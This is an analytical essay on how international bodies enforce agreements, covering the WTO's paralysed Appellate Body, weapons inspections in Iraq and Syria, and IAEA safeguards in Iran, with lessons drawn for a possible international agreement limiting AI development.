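They did this in a dispute over the European Union's rules for importing bananas, which favoured suppliers in former European colonies. The EU, then called the European Communities at the WTO, lost the case and introduced new rules on 1 January 1999, but the complainants said these still broke WTO law. The United States asked for permission to retaliate by $520 million. According to a case summary by the European Commission, the members authorised $191.4 million on 19 April 1999, after arbitration.

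Of the five tasks of enforcement, the WTO's judges and arbitrators carry out only part.

| Task | Who does it at the WTO |
|---|---|
| Making the rules | The members, by consensus |
| Inspecting | Mainly the states and exporters that a breach harms |
| Finding a breach | A panel and, until 2019, the Appellate Body |
| Choosing the penalty | The complainant, up to a limit that arbitrators set |
| Carrying it out | The complainant |

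The system reduces two of the dangers of mutual threats. A state can't lawfully punish another over a mistaken accusation, because a panel has to confirm the breach first, and the limit on retaliation makes escalation less likely. If the United States had imposed the full $520 million on its own authority, the EU could have called it an attack and retaliated. But the WTO doesn't solve the third problem, that punishment also hurts the punisher, because a government that raises tariffs makes imports more expensive for its own people.

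A penalty equal to the harm is also a weak deterrent. Suppose a tariff is worth 100 a year to the government that imposes it and costs its trading partner 80. Even if retaliation costs the violator the full 80, it still gains 20 a year by keeping the tariff. If the case takes three years and the penalty doesn't cover that time, the violator also keeps the 300 it has already gained. In the game between two AI developers, a detection lag had the same effect. At the WTO the delay comes from the procedure, since everyone can see the breach at once.

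Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds two aims in past WTO decisions. Retaliation in general is supposed to make the losing party comply, but when arbitrators set the amount, they have usually given priority to restoring the balance of concessions. Iklé doubted that such restorative measures would deter violations. This weakness is more tolerable in trade, where a few years of illegal tariffs cost money, than in AI, where illegal development over the same period could give a developer a decisive lead.

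Some members that lose disputes report for decades without complying fully. In April 2026, the United States told the other members that it would confer with Congress about the part of a ruling on Japanese steel that it had not yet carried out. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) lists that report as the 269th addendum in its series. At the same meeting, the EU submitted the 207th addendum in a case about its approval of genetically modified crops, and the United States complained that approvals were still too slow.

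### Ecuador's permission to punish Europe

Ecuador, a major banana exporter, also won against the EU. On 8 November 1999 it asked for permission to retaliate by $450 million, according to the arbitrators' decision, *European Communities* (2017, online edition). On 18 May 2000 the members authorised $201.6 million, slightly more than they had authorised for the United States.

The two permissions were for nearly equal amounts, because the amount depended on the harm to the complainant and not on the size of its economy, but they weren't equally useful. Suppose a small country buys $500 million of goods a year from a trading bloc whose exports total $1 trillion. If it stops $200 million of that trade, it loses 40 percent of its imports from the bloc, while the bloc loses 0.02 percent of its exports. In an early draft of their paper, Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2021) note that large states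 have less to fear from retaliation by poorer partners and can break their commitments more often.

WTO rules give small states some help by letting them retaliate outside the sector where a breach occurred. A complainant should normally stay within that sector, but if that isn't practical or effective, it can turn to other sectors under the same agreement and then to other agreements. Ecuador asked to suspend obligations on services and intellectual property as well as goods. Withdrawing protection from foreign patents or copyrights can hurt their owners without making imports more expensive at home, so it suits a small country better than a tariff.

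Even then, Ecuador had to act alone. The WTO authorises the complainant to retaliate but doesn't ask other members to join in, even if they also want the rule upheld. That is a poor model for an AI agreement, because a breach could endanger every member and a country with no advanced AI can't threaten to resume a race. Such a country would depend on a rule obliging larger members to carry out the penalty. It might also withhold something the violator needs, such as minerals, chip-making equipment or sites for data centres, if the agreement allowed retaliation outside AI, as the WTO allows it outside the sector in dispute.

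The ruling may help a small state more than the permission to retaliate does. It comes from people who don't work for either side, so it gives other governments a reason to believe the complaint. But a large state that ignores the ruling may lose little besides its reputation.

### How one member emptied the court

The Appellate Body had seven seats and heard appeals against panel reports on points of law, with three judges on each case. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, while the sitting judges' terms ran out. On 10 December 2019 two of the last three judges left, and the body could no longer hear appeals.

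The United States accused the judges of exceeding their mandate. Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding, rulings can't add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. The US Trade Representative argues that the Appellate Body did so anyway, and that this matters for sovereignty because the United States could become subject to rules Congress never approved. In October 2026 the US delegation listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. St. James's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* includes rulings against US cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees among the grievances.

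Heldt and colleagues call this a typical case of slippage, in which an agent shifts policy towards its own preferences. In a footnote, however, they give another interpretation, that the first Trump administration had different aims from earlier governments and set out to paralyse the system.

Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. Several US administrations blocked judges, and Heldt and colleagues cite a 2012 complaint that the court was creating its own rules, so the charge wasn't a pretext invented in 2017. But the US position in 2026 goes beyond wanting more cautious judges. In April, the Trade Representative said that members would first need to consider whether a reformed system was possible at all. If the US only wanted to correct 56 rulings, it would probably have named the changes that would satisfy it.

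Most of the other members want the court restored. At the meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. Colombia argued that the treaty requires members to fill them as they arise and that talks on reform are no reason to keep the court closed. The United States refused again, saying it couldn't accept a fully working court while those talks continued.

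In *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU complains that members have lost their guaranteed access to binding, independent and impartial rulings with a right of appeal. A further defence is that judges have to choose a meaning for vague clauses, which negotiators often write because they can't agree. The losing side may see that choice as a new obligation. This doesn't prove that all 56 US examples are wrong, but any court that decides cases will draw some complaints of this kind.

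The dispute also exposes a weakness in defining slack as action that the principal doesn't want. The WTO's principal is a group of 166 members, and many of them may think the court is doing its job even when the United States thinks it is exceeding its authority. An AI body would face this problem whenever it ruled on a new technique that its founding treaty didn't mention, because the losing side could always say that it had never agreed to the rule.

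A WTO member that loses a case can't veto the ruling, because rejecting a ruling requires consensus among the members. But any single member could stop the court by blocking the appointment of judges, which also requires consensus. Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding, there is no consensus if even one member present formally objects.

Malis and colleagues offer their theory as one explanation for challenges like this one. A court with many past decisions and the support of most members has less reason to please the strongest member. The studies they cite suggest that the judges avoided some rulings against the United States, but if so, the judges didn't avoid enough to keep its support.

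### Appeals into the void

Panels still hear cases, but the losing side can now appeal to a court with no judges. The members can't adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so the complainant can't get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that most panel reports have ended this way.

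The United States also did this in February 2026, when it appealed a ruling on some of its clean-energy tax credits to the court it was keeping closed (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Yet the United States has also brought 124 complaints, more than any other member, so the empty court works against it whenever it wins a case.

Governments seem to use the WTO's dispute system much less than they did before the court closed, although Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system has stopped working. *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that members had brought 55 new disputes during the paralysis by October 2026, or about eight a year if that figure covers the whole period. The WTO numbers its disputes in order, and Brazil's complaint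 is number 646, so members must have brought roughly 590 in the 25 years before the court closed, or about 24 a year. Other causes may have contributed to the fall.

Some disputes end without a final ruling. In November 2026, for example, China and Türkiye asked WTO members to postpone a decision on a panel report about Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles while they looked for a solution. Even unenforceable panel findings can help such talks. But the side that can appeal into the void has more bargaining power, because it loses little if the talks fail.

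In March 2020, sixteen other members created a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which uses an existing treaty clause to send appeals between participants to arbitrators. After Vietnam joined in October 2025, it covered 58 members and 59.5 percent of world trade, according to MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025), and Barbados later became the 60th. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom among the participants in March 2026, but not the United States or India. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years and hope the substitute will one day serve every member.

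The arrangement shows that willing states can quickly replace a court when one member blocks it. It works for trade because China and the EU gain from settling their own disputes even if the United States doesn't take part. An agreement to limit AI would be harder to maintain among only some states. If the state with the most advanced developers stayed outside, the others would be limiting their own AI while it moved ahead, and even a fair court among themselves wouldn't help them.

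Meanwhile, the United States has been enforcing its trade demands itself. It imposed the duties on Brazil under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. US officials investigated Brazilian policies on subjects from digital payments to deforestation, decided in June 2026 that some of them harmed American interests, and applied the 25 percent duty from 22 July. The United States thus made the accusation, investigated it, ruled on it and chose the penalty. If Brazil wins its case, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases, and so block the ruling. Brazil would then have to give up or threaten retaliation without the WTO's permission.

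### Protecting a court from its strongest member

In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void. An AI agreement could include a similar rule from the start, under which the first ruling stands if too few appeal judges are in office. It could also keep judges in office until members choose their successors, or let a large majority of members appoint new ones. Any of these rules would have made it much harder for one member to stop the WTO's dispute system by blocking appointments.

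They would also leave a powerful state that disliked the court with fewer ways to object short of leaving the agreement. That risk might be acceptable for trade, but the departure of a leading power could end an AI agreement. Members might do better to let each state reject a limited number of candidates, perhaps one for each vacancy, and to let a large majority correct the court's interpretation of a rule for future cases. A state that thought the judges had gone too far could then try to change the rule or the next appointment while the court stayed open.

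## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Syria

The WTO can only authorize a wronged member to retaliate. The weapons inspectors sent to Iraq from 1991 and to Syria from 2013 had stronger backing, because powerful states openly threatened to bomb each country if it didn't cooperate. Both cases combined a third-party body with coercive threats.

### What the inspectors in Iraq could do

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest.

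UNSCOM had wider powers than states competing over AI are likely to grant any inspection body. It could fly its own helicopters over Iraq, install cameras and stop vehicles. According to a United Nations chronology, the Security Council also insisted that UNSCOM alone could decide which sites and documents were open to inspection and which items Iraq had to destroy.

Of the five enforcement tasks, UNSCOM therefore handled inspection, most of the work of finding breaches, and some of the rule-making, since it decided what the ban covered. It had no power over penalties. The Council kept economic sanctions on Iraq and reviewed them in light of UNSCOM's reports, and member states carried out any bombing.

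By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, as the United Nations' *UNSCOM Main Achievements* (1998) records. It also had Iraq's main biological weapons factory demolished.

Iraq had tried to hide much of its arsenal. In April 1991 it declared 53 missiles and denied having a biological weapons programme. Eleven months later it admitted to another 89 missiles and said it had secretly destroyed most of the undeclared weapons itself. In July 1995, after UNSCOM had collected what it called irrefutable evidence, Iraq admitted it had run an offensive biological programme, but said it had never put the agents into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had made biological weapons and handed over a large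 collection of documents, which it claimed Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm.

### When threats restored access

Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, and the UN chronology makes it possible to compare what happened next.

| Date | What Iraq did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | Held a team in a car park for four days to stop it leaving with nuclear documents | The Council's president threatened enforcement by member states | The team left with the documents |
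| January 1993 | Refused to let UNSCOM use its own aircraft | The US, Britain and France bombed sites in southern Iraq | Iraq let the flights resume |
| June 1993 | Refused to allow cameras at missile test stands | The Council warned of serious consequences | Iraq accepted the cameras |
| October 1994 | Threatened to end cooperation and sent troops towards Kuwait | The US sent troops to Kuwait, and the Council demanded a withdrawal | Iraq withdrew and resumed cooperation |
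| June 1996 | Kept teams out of several sites | The Council condemned Iraq, and UNSCOM's head negotiated | Iraq got special procedures for "sensitive" sites |
| November 1997 | Expelled UNSCOM's American staff | The Council banned some officials from travelling, and Russia mediated | The full team returned within about a week |
| October 1998 | Ended all cooperation | The US and Britain bombed Iraq in December | Inspectors stayed out for nearly four years |

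Threats worked best with narrow demands whose results everyone could see, such as letting a convoy leave or a plane land. The threatening states knew within days whether Iraq had given in. They could not enforce a demand for full disclosure in the same way, because nobody outside the Iraqi government knew when it had disclosed everything. Iraq admitted to its biological programme only after inspectors and a defector had uncovered it.

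Even when a threat got inspectors in, it often came too late to save the evidence. In July 1992, Iraq kept inspectors out of its Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks, and what they found afterwards suggested that somebody had removed material while they waited. In September 1997, a team waiting outside another site filmed people burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a river. An AI developer could delete the records of a training run much faster than people can burn documents.

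The Council also became less willing to back the inspectors, meeting Iraq's challenges "with diminishing vigor", according to the Washington Institute, a US research group. By 1998, only the United States and Britain were prepared to use force. That December, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. FAIR recounts that he withdrew his staff for their safety and the bombing began.

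The raids of 1993 and 1998 had opposite results. In 1993, Iraq could avoid further raids by letting the inspectors' planes fly. In 1998, the bombing ended after four days without any agreement on the inspectors' return. Iraq had already been punished, so it had little reason to readmit them. Carrying out the threat also meant losing the inspectors, who could tell whether Iraq was complying.

### American spies among the inspectors

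UNSCOM had few experts and little equipment of its own, so it borrowed both from governments. In early 1999, US newspapers reported that American intelligence had taken advantage of this arrangement.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first operation. To find hidden weapons, inspectors used scanners to listen to the radios of the Iraqi units that moved them. According to TIME, the scanners came from Israel, and inspectors at first carried them in backpacks. The United States also received intelligence from this work. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that US officials called this intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' mission.

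Gellman (1999) then described a second operation in the Washington Post. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 sites, and from March 1996 it sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations that US technicians had built. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. Neither Butler nor his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, knew about the antennas.

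Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The US State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. Butler reportedly told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had "been played for suckers".

This is an unusual form of capture, because Gellman's account doesn't suggest that the antennas changed any of UNSCOM's findings. The United States was using the inspectors' access for itself, and one official said it didn't want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. US officials knew that discovery could discredit arms inspections, but they thought it unlikely and considered the intelligence worth the risk. The United States would get all of that intelligence, but discovery would hurt every country that relied on inspectors.

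Any state that lends experts to an AI inspectorate will face the same temptation to spy. The temptation would probably be stronger with AI, because equipment that can check what a data centre is running might also copy a rival's model. The sixteen UN bodies in the previous section caused less dissatisfaction when members had more control over staffing, but in Iraq, the staff that a member supplied may have been working for that member.

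Iraq had ended all cooperation with the inspectors on 31 October 1998, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology, more than two months before the first reports, so the disclosures did not cause Iraq to shut them out. But Iraq had been accusing UNSCOM of spying for years, and had used the accusation to justify expelling its American staff in 1997. After the disclosures, the accusation looked at least partly true, so it was harder for other governments to insist that UNSCOM return.

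In March 1999, a UN panel on Iraqi disarmament concluded that most of the banned programmes were gone but that important gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the panel wanted future inspections to be "if anything, more intrusive" and to use UN employees wherever possible. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM later that year with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its own inspectors.

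This made UNMOVIC more independent but didn't get its inspectors into Iraq. They first arrived in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### A finding that Washington and London rejected

UNMOVIC had the same tasks as UNSCOM. In a paper, it grouped about 100 unresolved disarmament issues into 29 clusters, many of them about weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed but couldn't account for.

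On 14 February 2003, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his teams had found no banned weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He didn't claim that Iraq had none, since many items were still unaccounted for. In March, the inspectors were supervising the destruction of Al-Samoud missiles, which exceeded the permitted range, and Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March without waiting for him to finish.

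Afterwards, the invading countries sent their own team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. It reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only some old munitions, and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. Charles Duelfer, the group's leader at the time, had been the deputy head of UNSCOM. Gellman's sources had said that the CIA told Duelfer about the hidden antennas so that UNSCOM's headquarters wouldn't interfere.

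The inspectors had been right not to report any stockpiles, but their finding couldn't be enough to persuade a government that was already convinced the stockpiles existed. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that a country has banned weapons, and thinks inspectors would find them 60 percent of the time if they existed. By its own estimates, the government should see a 36 percent chance that the country has weapons and the inspectors miss them, and a 10 percent chance that it has none. After a clean report, the government should still be 36/46, or about 78 percent, sure that the weapons exist. If it thought inspectors would find them 95 percent of the time, the same report should reduce its confidence to about 31 percent.

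A member that has a low opinion of the inspectors can honestly reject an unwelcome finding. Iraq's earlier success in hiding weapons gave governments some reason for that opinion. But a government that wants a war also has a reason to keep its estimate of the inspectors low, and the calculation gives the same result whichever reason lies behind the estimate.

Members of an AI agreement could test their inspectors before they need to rely on them. For example, they might hide undeclared chips in a cooperating data centre and measure how often the inspectors find them. Everyone would then have the same estimate of the inspectors' detection rate. A powerful state could still ignore a clean report, but it would find it harder to claim that the inspectors always miss things.

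Iraq made its position worse by destroying weapons in secret. The ceasefire terms required international supervision of the destruction, and without it Iraq had only incomplete records to show that the weapons were gone. The Iraq Survey Group also thought that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he might still have some. A developer that secretly deletes a forbidden model will have the same trouble proving it, and might also want its rivals to overestimate what it has. An AI agreement could let developers who want to return to compliance invite inspectors to watch them do so, and could reduce the penalty for those who report their own breach.

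### Removing the head of the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons worldwide. In April 2002, eleven months before the invasion of Iraq, the OPCW's members dismissed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States.

The US government accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW's money, demoralising its staff and pursuing ill-considered initiatives. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the convention. Membership would have brought in OPCW inspectors and, in his view, weakened the American case for war.

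The official decision did little to settle which account was true. Bustani complained that the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", was extremely vague, and said that the members had given in to political pressure, according to a summary of his case on the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas. Members could also have had both bad management and an inconvenient policy in mind when they voted.

Brugger (2002) reports that the vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two thirds of the states that voted for or against, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the 98 delegations supported it. If abstentions had counted, the motion would have needed 66 votes and failed.

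Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232* set aside the decision to dismiss him, but the OPCW already had a new director-general, so the ruling came too late to protect his independence in office. Later heads of the organisation could see that upsetting its largest contributors might get them dismissed, even if a tribunal later ruled in their favour.

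Members of an AI agreement should be able to dismiss an incompetent chief inspector, but the agreement could require specific charges, a hearing before the vote and a two-thirds majority of everyone present. The inspector would then keep the job if just over a third of those present abstained or voted against dismissal. No voting rule offers this protection in an agreement between two powers, because each party is half the membership.

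### Syria hands over what it declared

On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States and some of its allies blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to strike. Syria then agreed to join the OPCW and surrender its chemical weapons to avoid the strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). American and Russian diplomats worked out the terms in Geneva, and the OPCW's executive council and the UN Security Council adopted them on 27 September.

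Ahmet Uzumcu (2024), the OPCW's director-general at the time, describes how it carried out the plan during a civil war. Sixty inspectors volunteered, more than the mission needed. Over thirty countries and the European Union contributed money, and several also provided ships or protection. The most toxic chemicals went to an American cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, whose crew neutralised them while OPCW inspectors watched. Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The receiving countries have destroyed all the chemicals that Syria shipped abroad in 2014.

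Neither the threat nor the OPCW could have done this alone. Syria stayed out of the convention for sixteen years after it took effect and joined only under threat of attack. But air strikes couldn't have safely removed hundreds of tonnes of toxic chemicals from a war zone. The OPCW gave Assad a way to comply that the United States could check and that his ally, Russia, could accept. A threat is more useful if the threatened party can prove that it has complied.

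The deal covered only what Syria chose to declare. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, and Uzumcu reported several times that it was incomplete and inaccurate. He now thinks Syria should have spent a probationary period under closer scrutiny before becoming a full member.

New reports of chemical attacks arrived within months. Under the convention, any member can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but none was willing to, and the director-general cannot order one. Uzumcu instead set up a fact-finding mission in 2014. After gunmen ambushed its convoy that May, it worked mainly from neighbouring countries, interviewing victims and testing samples. It examined more than seventy allegations and confirmed the use of chemical weapons in twenty of them.

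The mission could say that an attack had happened but not who was responsible. Uzumcu concedes that it failed to deter further attacks, though he believes there would have been more without it.

### Getting round a veto

The Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 by creating the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which could name the attackers. Russia voted for it but became hostile to it a few months later, after Russian forces had joined the war on Assad's side. The investigators later blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In late 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

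Supporters of the investigation then took it to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. In spring 2018, 65 OPCW members, a third of the total, called a special meeting of all members, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). In June the meeting voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself. Its new team later found Syrian forces responsible for several attacks, including one on the town of Douma in April 2018.

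The OPCW's members gave it the power to name attackers only for Syria. According to the same statement, extending that power to any country was "out of the question" in 2018, and members would have to decide on each new country separately. Many states would apparently let an investigator judge a government they already suspected, but would not risk being judged themselves. A developer that wants an AI inspectorate with broad powers would therefore do well to settle those powers before anyone knows who will be accused first.

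After this change, the OPCW was responsible for more of the work of finding a breach than UNSCOM had been, although UNSCOM had much stronger rights of access.

| Task | UNSCOM in Iraq | OPCW in Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rules | Security Council, with UNSCOM deciding which items they covered | OPCW members and the Security Council |
| Inspecting | UNSCOM, at any site it chose | OPCW, with Syrian cooperation |
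| Finding a breach | UNSCOM and the Security Council | OPCW staff, who could also name attackers from 2018 |
| Choosing the penalty | Security Council, or states acting on their own | OPCW members, or states acting on their own |
| Carrying it out | Member states | OPCW members for lost voting rights, and states for sanctions and strikes |

The OPCW's own penalty was slow and mild. In July 2020, its executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, along with all its remaining chemical weapons. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. This was the first time they had suspended a member's rights.

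States that wanted a heavier penalty didn't wait for the OPCW. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, days after a sarin attack. A year later it bombed Syria again, with Britain and France, in response to the attack in Douma. OPCW investigators hadn't yet reached the town, so their finding came too late to reduce the risk of punishing the wrong party. This is an argument for giving inspectors under an AI agreement a short deadline for a preliminary finding, since a state that fears a rival's decisive lead is even less likely to wait for years.

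### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has let inspectors into places that Assad's government had kept closed. In March 2025, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council it was "undeniable" that Assad's government had concealed part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Global Issues' *Post-Assad Syria faces critical test over eliminating chemical weapons* (2025).

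The scale of the concealment is still unclear. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports more than 100 other locations that may have been involved. By May 2026, inspectors had visited over 20 of these and thought at least four might belong on Syria's list, but they needed to investigate further. That month they also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The remaining sites may hold much less, since inspectors went to some high-priority ones first.

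Cooperation hasn't solved every problem. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the army is investigating. Fighting in the region also forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks in spring 2026. Still, Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in August they verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Syria says it has given the inspectors more than 100,000 pages of documents.

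For over ten years, inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete but couldn't establish what was missing. Repeated demands, the suspension of Syria's voting rights and two rounds of missile strikes failed to get inspectors the access they gained after the government fell. A government that survives by hiding something may prefer almost any outside punishment to letting inspectors find it, and an AI agreement can't depend on such a government falling.

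The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing its "constructive engagement", according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The original terms required Syria to first fix every problem with its declaration, and in May the OPCW still considered none of the required steps complete. But OPCW members had relaxed those terms in November 2025 to let the executive council consider partial progress. The original terms would have kept punishing the new government for weapons that Assad had hidden, even though it was helping inspectors find them.

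## The International Atomic Energy Agency in Iran

The threat of bombing sometimes got inspectors into buildings that Iraq's government wanted to keep closed, but bombing has kept them out of sites in Iran. The IAEA had inspected Iran's nuclear sites for decades when Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025. By early December 2026, its inspectors still hadn't returned to any of the sites hit in those attacks.

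### How the agency keeps count of uranium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons and requires them to let the IAEA check that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each signs a safeguards agreement promising to declare its nuclear material, report changes and admit inspectors. Iran's agreement has been in force since 1974.

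Inspectors check these declarations through material accounting. For example, if a plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. Inspectors weigh and sample what is there, and the operator has to explain any shortfall too large to be a measurement error. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anybody has moved the material. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is interrupted, inspectors have to count everything again, and they may never learn when missing material left or where it went.

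Accounting can't find material that a state never declared. The IAEA therefore asks states to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Another rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to submit design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it. Under the original rule, the state could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement might need the same early notice for data centres, so that inspectors could plan how to monitor them before they opened.

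The agency's director-general, currently Rafael Grossi, reports inspection results to a Board of Governors of 35 states. The Board votes on whether a state is in non-compliance, and no member has a veto. It can then refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, although any of the five permanent members can block them. IAEA staff therefore inspect and establish most of the facts, while states formally find a breach, choose the penalty and carry it out.

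### The 2006 referral and the 2015 deal

After an exile group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally while the agency investigated. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran responded the same month by ceasing to apply the protocol, which reduced inspectors' access. Between 2006 and 2010, the Council passed six resolutions demanding an end to enrichment, most of which also imposed or tightened sanctions, but Iran kept enriching.

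Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor its uranium mines and the workshops that made its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

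The deal included an unusual mechanism, called snapback, for getting around the Security Council veto. If a party complained to the Council that Iran had seriously broken the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them as it normally would. Snapback is probably the closest real arrangement for punishing states to the certain fine in the two-developer game, because nobody had to win a vote to impose the penalty.

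Snapback applied only to Iran. The United States faced no comparable penalty if it withheld the sanctions relief it had promised, and the IAEA had no authority to judge whether it had done so. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran's only practical response was to break the deal's nuclear limits, which it began doing a year later. An AI agreement between unequal powers would have the same flaw if inspectors could find the weaker party in breach but nobody could judge whether the stronger party had delivered the benefits it promised.

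### Did inspection work while the deal held?

The agency detected breaches in Iran's declared nuclear activities. Its quarterly reports from 2016 to 2018 show Iran enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keeping its stockpile below 300 kilograms. Iran slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, twice in 2016, and inspectors caught it both times. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the United States left the nuclear deal. When it crossed them in July 2019, inspectors confirmed each breach within days.

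Inspectors did less well at places Iran hadn't declared. In 2018, Israel published nuclear documents that its agents had stolen in Tehran, and then identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium traces. The agency later concluded that Iran had stored undeclared nuclear material or contaminated equipment at the site until 2018, when the deal was in force. The items seem to have come from a much older programme, so they don't show that Iran was building a bomb under the deal. But the agency's clean reports on the declared plants hadn't covered the warehouse, and inspectors needed a rival state's intelligence to find it.

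In November 2024, the Board was still asking Iran for "technically credible explanations" of traces at undeclared sites, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. The Board had already censured Iran that June.

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. Ordinary accounting continued at the declared plants and remained accurate. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, or 98 percent, and estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. Despite this accurate accounting, the inspectors could not stop Iran from building a dangerous stockpile.

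The agency worked in Iran under the same safeguards agreement before, during and after the deal. Iran gave it the most access when clean reports brought relief from sanctions and attacks on nuclear plants were rare. Iran also had less to hide then, because it had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, so we can't tell from the reports how much was due to good inspection and how much to a good bargain. The reports do show that inspectors could reliably check numerical limits at known sites when the inspected state benefited from their findings.

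### A finding one day, an attack the next

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance again. It cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, which is weaker than finding that Iran had diverted any.

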